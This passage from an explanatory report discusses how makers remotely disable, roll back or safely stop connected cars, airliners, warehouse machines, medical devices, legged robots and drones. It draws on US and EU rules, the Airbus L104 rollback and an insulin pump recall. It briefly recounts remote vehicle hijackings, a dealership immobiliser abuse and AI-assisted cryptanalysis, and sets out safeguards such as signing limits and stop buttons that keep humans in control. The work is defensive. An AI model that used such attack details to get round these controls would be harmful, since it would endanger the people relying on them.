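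Lost contact with a server probably also caused the Baidu robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026. The Jeep hybrids that lost power in October 2025 had received a faulty update from their manufacturer. None of these companies immobilised anything deliberately.

In the clearest case of deliberate misuse, which Wired reported in 2010, a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The dealership had fitted immobilisers to enforce loan payments. The former employee found the list of customers and worked through it in alphabetical order. The immobilisers could prevent a car from starting but could not stop a moving one, so people were stranded at home or at work rather than in traffic. A limit on the number of cars that one login could disable would have spared most of the customers.

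### The American rule on Chinese and Russian technology

The main American response to these risks is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), a Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles. The bureau argues that the Chinese and Russian governments can compel companies to cooperate with their intelligence services, which could then collect data from American cars or manipulate them remotely.

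The rule bans the import and sale of new cars containing certain technology from companies linked to China or Russia. It covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, and the software for automated driving systems. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies under Chinese or Russian control may not sell any connected cars in the United States, even ones built there.

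The bureau first considered regulating driver assistance and battery management too, but narrowed the rule after companies asked it to. A Chinese supplier could therefore still provide the perception model for a lane-keeping function. The narrower rule is defensible, because changing a car remotely normally requires access to its radio link. But the supplier would write updates that the carmaker passes on to its cars, so the carmaker has to check them.

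The regulation exempts vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), according to its online text, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025). A full-size electric city bus, the kind of vehicle that worried Ruter, weighs far more, so the rule would not cover it.

In June 2026 Polestar, a Chinese-controlled Swedish brand, lost its authorisation to sell new cars in the United States from model year 2027. Brown (2026), in *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule*, reports that existing owners will keep access to Polestar's service network. Ford asked for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

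Congress may soon go further. On 3 December 2026, lawmakers from both parties and both chambers announced an agreement on the Connected Vehicle Security Act. The Select Committee on the CCP's announcement, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), devotes at least as much space to protecting American jobs as to security. The House version adds Iran and North Korea to the listed countries and would ban vehicles mainly designed or made in those countries from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). From 2030 it would also cover some electronics in electric car batteries, which the current rule leaves out. The House may consider the bill in the week of 7 December, but neither chamber has passed it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked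 vehicles* (2026).

Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reports that new cars with driver assistance in China will have to support continuous safety monitoring and remote management. Chinese makers will therefore have to build the kind of access that American officials fear into the cars they sell at home.

### Europe's company-by-company approach

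The European Commission proposed in January 2026 that the EU should be able to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks and exclude suppliers with ties to them from essential infrastructure. Member states have reportedly dropped this plan for fear of Chinese retaliation (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Regulators would instead examine individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that failing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

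In November more than a dozen members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether cars from the Chinese maker BYD pose a security threat. AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026) also reports that the US military had banned BYD's vehicles from its Kadena base in Japan a month earlier, without giving specific reasons.

Examining companies one by one takes longer than banning a country's products, but it can consider what a maker's equipment does. Neither approach protects against an intruder who breaks into a trusted maker's servers. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek took over was an American car. Ruter's firewall is useful partly because it works the same way regardless of who built the bus.

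### Cutting access also cuts off fixes

The main objection to all these restrictions is that makers use the same connection to repair dangerous faults. Nobody can use an over-the-air update to stop the VDL bus or to repair it. If a depot can update ten buses a night by cable, a fleet of 300 will take a month. Fixes that require a workshop visit also tend to reach fewer vehicles, as the earlier recalls showed.

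The American rule reduces this problem by applying only to new cars, so it does not require anyone to disconnect cars already on the road. A software update does not by itself require a new declaration to the government either. But the rule makes some older software harder to maintain. Carmakers may keep using Chinese or Russian code written before 17 March 2026 in new cars only if no company linked to those countries changes it afterwards. According to Venable's *BIS Connected Vehicle Rule Requires Vehicle Software to be Disconnected from China* (2026), other companies must do all the patching.

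This condition is especially awkward for trained models. A programmer with the source code can often repair ordinary software that someone else wrote, but a new team retraining a driving model also needs the training data, the test scenes and the tools used to produce the model. A carmaker that bought only the finished model may be unable to make a forward fix. Restoring an unaltered older version appears to be allowed, so the rule may lead carmakers to roll back even where a new version would be safer.

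Ruter's delay is a better compromise for most updates. The operator could hold each update for two days, try it on a single bus and then release it to the rest. Inspectors cannot tell from a model's weights how it will drive, so they need to watch that bus on real routes. An urgent brake fix should not have to wait two days, so the operator also needs a faster procedure and someone on call to run it.

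### Safeguards for a disable command

The simplest safeguard is to leave out commands that the maker does not need. To withdraw a faulty lane-keeping function, the maker needs a command that disables only that function. If the car has no command that immobilises it, an intruder can't misuse one. The maker also loses the ability to stop a stolen car, but most owners would probably accept that if they knew the risk of including the command.

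The table lists protections for the commands that remain. The delays are illustrative.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Act only at the next start | A sudden loss at speed or in a bend | The rest of the trip, often half an hour |
| Never cut the driver's own steering or braking | The most dangerous use of a stolen command | None, but a fault in the brakes needs another remedy |
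| Require two approvals | Misuse or a slip by one employee | About 15 minutes if both people are on call |
| Limit how many vehicles change at once | The loss of a whole fleet | About four hours for a million cars |
| Let commands expire | An old order taking effect after the repair | None for connected cars, but others must wait for a new order |
| Log every command | Concealment, and confusion about why a car stopped | Practically none |
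| Give the person on board a way to reach safety | Stranding someone in a dangerous place | A few more minutes of use |

The limit on how many products can receive an order at once causes the longest delay but gives the most protection. Suppose a maker with a fleet of one million cars sends an order to 100 of them, then every hour sends it to ten times as many as the hour before, until the whole fleet is covered. The last cars receive the order after four hours. If an intruder sent the order and someone notices and stops it after 90 minutes, it reaches 1,100 cars instead of a million.

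In the earlier lane-keeping example, the faulty function caused 0.006 more injury crashes per hour across the fleet than driving without it. If that fleet had a million cars, the limit, the approvals and the wait for the next start would together add about 0.03 injury crashes, far fewer than switching the function off in moving cars would add.

If a fault causes one injury crash an hour, the same delays would lead to nearly five crashes. In that case, the maker could shorten each wait from an hour to ten minutes, so that the last cars receive the order after 40 minutes. But an intruder would also choose the fast procedure, so it should require an extra approval from someone outside the team that normally sends commands.

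If the limit is a setting on the server that sends the commands, an intruder who controls the server can remove it. A separate device could instead hold the signing key and sign no more than the permitted number of orders an hour. Each order would name the cars it applies to, so that nobody could reuse it on other cars. Uptane similarly divides authority between two servers.

Requiring two approvals protects better against a rogue employee than against a shared mistake. If both people look at the same faulty dashboard, both will probably approve. The second person should check different evidence, such as recordings from a few of the cars.

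A remote order and its effect need separate expiry rules. An order to disable lane-keeping should lapse if a car does not receive it within a day or so, since the car may have been repaired by the time it reconnects. Once lane-keeping is off, though, it should stay off until a fix arrives, because otherwise the fault would return. Immobilisation, by contrast, should end automatically unless the maker renews it. Otherwise, a maker that goes bankrupt or loses its cryptographic keys could leave customers with cars that never start again.

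Even an immobilisation command that takes effect only at the next start can strand someone, such as at a mountain car park in winter or in the path of a wildfire. An immobilised car could therefore let its driver travel a limited distance at low speed. A thief could also use this allowance, but only for a few kilometres.

For the same reason, a car with a human driver, unlike a driverless one, should never stop just because it has lost contact with a server.

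### Replaceable signatures

All these protections depend on the car checking a digital signature to verify that a command is genuine. If someone can forge signatures, forged commands will look genuine. Requiring two approvals will not help if both rely on the same broken signature method.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Carmakers cannot tell from the statement whether their update systems are affected, because it does not name the algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. On 2 December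 2026, eight technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

A carmaker has a harder task, because a car sold today may still be on the road in 2046 and its signature-checking code may be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Newer signature schemes can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but it would have been a serious problem for a maker that had built HAWK permanently into its cars.

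Cars therefore need a way to replace both their keys and the method that checks signatures. The maker has to send the replacement before attackers can forge the old signatures, because the car will verify it with the old method. After that, attackers can send a false replacement, and the only safe repair is in a workshop.

A car could also require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. This would add little delay. A common elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes and one of the NIST post-quantum signatures about 2,400. A mobile connection can easily carry that much data, but it may be too much for an old control unit with little memory.

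Rolling back to an older release may also restore the old signature check. The maker therefore has to add the new check to its fallback version and block all releases older than that.

Some cars will miss the change in signing method. If 1 percent of a million cars do not receive it, 10,000 will still accept commands signed the old way. The maker could set a date after which a car ignores disable commands signed only the old way but otherwise drives normally. The maker could then no longer switch off a faulty function in those cars remotely, and would have to ask their owners to visit a workshop.

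## Aircraft, machinery, medical devices and robots

A maker can disable lane-keeping in a parked car with little risk, because the car is safe and the driver can manage without the function. Other products differ on both points. An airliner is safe on the ground but cannot stop in the air, an insulin pump has to keep working while its user sleeps, and a walking robot needs power to stay upright.

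### The Airbus rollback of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The French investigation agency BEA writes in its summary, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably began as control switched between two flight computers.

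The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer, which moves the surfaces that tilt the nose and roll the aircraft. It runs conventional software, not a trained model. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, describes a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of this computer when it runs software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move by themselves and overstress the aircraft's structure. All earlier software versions for the same hardware were unaffected. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, attributes the vulnerability to a software update.

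Software can make a computer more sensitive to radiation. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a high-energy particle can flip a single bit of data, and that well-designed software can limit the damage, for example by keeping three copies of each critical value. He suspects that L104 added a function without enough such protection. This is a guess, because the investigation was still open and Airbus had released no further details.

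On 28 November Airbus told airlines to return the affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before their next flight. EASA made this compulsory the same day. Mechanics loaded the old software or, where they could not, replaced both computers with units that already had it. Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, while American Airlines expected about two, according to CTV News.

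Airbus (2025) said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed work. The number of rollbacks was probably lower, since several airlines found fewer affected jets than they had first feared. In the United States, the directive covered 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 had a configuration that might need the change, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

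The main exception was for aircraft parked away from a workshop. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order, still allows up to three flights without passengers to a place where mechanics can do the work, provided the flights stay within normal reach of a diversion airport.

### Why grounding made it safe

CTV News reported that about 3,000 A320-family jets were in the air when Airbus issued its alert. Each could finish its trip without landing early or changing anything in flight, and then stay on the ground until mechanics had restored the old software. Under the earlier decision rule, the harm from switching over was close to zero, although cancelled flights cost money and may have led some travellers to go by road, which is more dangerous than flying.

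Airbus could act on limited evidence, one incident and a possible cause, because grounding an aircraft for a few hours injures nobody, while a structural failure could kill everyone on board. A car maker with the same evidence about emergency braking would find it harder to decide whether to disable the function, because its customers would keep driving without it.

Grounding the aircraft also let people check the work. Airbus instructed mechanics to load one computer at a time, with a circuit breaker open and tagged, and to read back the version number after each upload. A car that updates itself overnight has to do these checks automatically.

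The rollback still ran into several problems that car makers also face. Daily Sabah's *Majority of recalled A320 jets received required update* (2025) reports that Airbus lacked a full real-time record of which version each aircraft had, and that its first alert contained no serial numbers, so airlines had to work out which jets were affected. The software is installed by cable from a portable loader, which keeps out remote attackers, but at least one major airline had too few loaders. Some older jets needed new computers, which took longer.

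The parts catalogue was also an obstacle to restoring the old version, because it restricted which computers could replace which. Airbus told airlines to disregard the relevant restrictions until it amended the catalogue. The restrictions were similar to anti-rollback protection in a car's software, but much easier to lift.

Airlines probably also lost something useful by rolling back, possibly including safety improvements, because Airbus's alert lists L104 as supporting a package called "Safety Beyond Standard". EASA's July 2026 directive lets airlines install later versions that do not have the fault, so the rollback is a stopgap until a corrected version is ready.

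### What the EU asks of autonomous machines

A driverless warehouse truck can usually stop where it is. The EU's new Machinery Regulation treats stopping as the normal response to danger but attaches conditions to it. The regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). It mostly excludes cars, farm tractors and aircraft because they have their own rules.

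The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can perform its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such machinery must let a supervisor monitor it remotely. The only remote actions the supervisor may take are to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are running. The machine must keep performing its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, so a start command should not make it drive into someone.

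The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. Under another provision, a failed connection must not create a hazard. Together, these rules require a warehouse truck that loses its wireless link to stop without dropping its pallet or endangering people nearby. Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan stopped on an elevated road, apparently for a similar reason.

An emergency stop must end the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". It may trigger a protective movement where necessary, such as opening a press to free a trapped hand. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine, only make restarting possible.

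These provisions do not apply to a machine's travelling function, which has separate rules on slowing down, braking and staying still under every permitted load, speed and slope. If the power fails, the machine must not drop anything it is holding. A truck with a raised load therefore needs a mechanism that holds the load without power. Otherwise, the supervisor's safest command could cause the load to fall and crush someone.

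The regulation also helps with rollbacks. A machine must be able to identify its installed safety software, and must log the versions uploaded after it goes on sale and keep that log for five years. An investigator could then establish which version was running at the time of an accident. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A manufacturer that documents its fallback version in advance therefore has a good argument that restoring that version is not a substantial modification.

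It must always be possible to correct a machine whose behaviour evolves through learning, to keep it safe. The machine must not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard. These requirements are less strict than the UN's ban on automated cars that learn while in use.

### The AI Act's stop button

The EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. An organisation using the system must suspend it if normal use may endanger people.

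These duties apply directly to few vehicles. The Act's first annex has two lists of product laws, and the high-risk duties apply directly to products under the first, which in the original Act included lifts, toys, machinery and medical devices. Cars, tractors, trains and aircraft fall under the second list. For them, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to each industry's own rules, so a robotaxi's rules on stopping come from vehicle law. The European Commission must take the AI Act into account when it develops these industry rules.

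Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved machinery to the second list too. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between the two laws. The main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will go into the Machinery Regulation instead, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

The amendments also postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products on the first list. None of the duties to stop or correct a high-risk system applies yet.

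Finally, the amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component", one of the categories that make AI in a product high-risk. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the term excludes AI intended solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance. The provider decides what the AI is intended for. The exclusion is reasonable for a program that plans efficient routes round a warehouse, but people can come to rely on a convenience feature for their safety, as drivers do with lane-keeping. A provider might then have no duty under the Act to build in a safe stop for a function whose sudden loss would hurt someone.

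### Medical AI and planned changes

Since December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The maker can then make the changes the plan describes without applying again.

The FDA's guidance for AI functions, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third weighs the benefits and risks of each change. If a retrained model fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker should record the failure and not release the model.

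Suppose an AI tool reads brain scans and moves likely strokes to the top of a radiologist's list. The approved version catches 90 percent of strokes. The plan might allow the maker to retrain the model on images from new scanners, as long as the retrained model still catches at least 90 percent in a new test set. The plan would not cover a new use, such as detecting tumours.

Monitoring continues after release. In joint principles from October 2023, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators call for ways to detect when a change misses its performance criteria, and to revert it or stop rolling it out. The law lets the FDA require the maker to notify users if a device does not work as the plan intended. These documents do not set a numerical threshold for reverting a change, so the maker has to propose one.

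The threshold for rollback is hard to choose because a tool's results vary by chance. Even if the retrained stroke tool still catches 90 percent of strokes, it has about a 2.5 percent chance of catching 40 or fewer of the next 50 at any one hospital, which would look like a serious decline. Across 100 hospitals, the maker would expect two or three such false alarms. It could switch those hospitals back to the earlier model while it investigates, which would do little harm if the earlier model works with their scanners.

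The FDA may approve a plan for changing a medical device only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. This makes rollback easier in one respect, because the original version should be an acceptable fallback, at least while the scanners and patients resemble those for which the FDA approved it. Under the UN's vehicle rules, by contrast, returning to old software may require new checks or a new approval.

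The hospital can also switch the stroke tool off. Radiologists would then read the scans in their usual order, so some patients would wait longer, but the staff would still know how to do the work.

### An insulin pump that must not stop

A person with type 1 diabetes who uses an insulin pump has no such spare capacity. The pump delivers a small, steady flow of fast-acting insulin, and the body keeps almost none in reserve. If the flow stops, blood sugar rises, and ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids, can begin within hours.

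In March 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app that works with its t:slim X2 pump. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone's operating system relaunching it each time. The resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery, and the pump could shut down earlier than its user expected. The recall covered about 86,000 devices in the United States, and the FDA had counted 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April. Tandem fixed the fault in a newer version of the app.

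The app was conventional software and did not calculate doses, but the harm came from the pump shutting down, so the case shows why remotely switching off a faulty pump would be dangerous. The pump gives a warning before its battery runs out, but a user may be asleep, and someone who is awake still needs a charger or an insulin pen.

If a future pump's dosing model were faulty, the maker would do better to disable the model and run the pump in degraded operation, delivering insulin at a rate the user and doctor had set in advance. If the fault had delivered far too much insulin, however, the pump should stop at once and sound an alarm, because dangerously low blood sugar can develop faster than ketoacidosis. Users routinely disconnect their pumps to shower, so a short interruption is usually safe, but one that lasts all night is not.

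### Robots that fall when the power goes off

When a fixed robot arm loses power, brakes can lock its joints, and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot has no such option. Its weight sits high above two small feet, and its motors constantly shift that weight to keep it upright. Without power its knees buckle. Locking the joints would keep its posture but not its balance, so it would topple like a felled tree. The top of a stiff object of height *L* that falls this way reaches the ground at a speed of

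*v* = √(3*gL*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, this is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A robot with buckling knees would land more slowly, but a person standing next to it could still be badly hurt.

Standards for machine controls define three types of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. Only the first two can serve as emergency stops, because they cut the power. A legged robot can use a category 1 stop to crouch or sit before its motors switch off. The software interface for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, offers both an immediate power cut and a "settle then cut" command.

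Sitting down takes a moment, though, and relies on the balance software. If that software is faulty, the robot may thrash about instead. A sensible design would give the controlled stop a short time limit and then cut the power anyway. The robot might still fall, but it could no longer push or chase anyone.

ISO has been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Cutting power to such a robot can make it fall, so the drafters have to decide what counts as a safe stop and how far away people should be when it happens. Until such a standard is in place, keeping people out of falling distance is the most dependable protection, because it works however the robot stops.

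The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows a machine to stop without cutting its energy supply where operation requires this, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. A robot could therefore stop by standing still under power. But it will fall if it stands until its battery is empty, so it should sit down while it still has enough charge.

Most small drones fall if their motors stop. A four-rotor drone has no wings to glide on, so if it loses power 50 metres up, it hits the ground about three seconds later at up to 113 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering uses power continuously, so the drone can do it only for a limited time. Landing nearby or flying back to the launch point is safer, but both require working motors and at least a rough estimate of the drone's position.

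Cutting the motors can still be right if the drone is heading for a crowd and the field below it is empty. For several classes of drone, EU rules require a drone that loses contact with its pilot to either recover the link or end its flight in a way that reduces the effect on people. Drones in some classes for riskier flights must also have a way to be forced down that does not depend on the autopilot. A parachute makes the impact less violent but needs enough height to open.

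### Where each product can safely stop

The table shows whether each product has a safe resting state, whether its users can do without it for a while, and who takes over.

| Product | Safe resting state | Can use pause? | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with lane-keeping | Parked, or driven by hand | Yes | The driver |
| Robotaxi | Parked off the road | Yes, after the trip | Onboard fallback, then a recovery crew |
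| Airliner | On the ground | Yes, between flights | In flight, the other computers and the pilots |
| Warehouse truck | Stopped, with its load secure | Usually | Workers with another truck |
| Stroke-detection tool | Off | Yes, with some delay to care | Radiologists |
| Insulin pump | Delivering at a preset rate | Only briefly | The user, with an insulin pen |
| Two-legged robot | Sitting or lying down | Usually | Workers, once it is down |
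| Drone | On the ground | Yes, after landing | Onboard fallback or the remote pilot |

Only a few of these products are safe when switched off, and several need working software to reach a safe state. The airliner also needs working software, but it lands at the end of every flight anyway, so Airbus only had to set its deadline at landing.

An insulin pump runs day and night, but its users interrupt the flow every two or three days to replace the tubing, when they are awake and have their supplies at hand. A maker that needs to restore older dosing software could ask them to install it then, and to keep an insulin pen within reach until the pump is running again.
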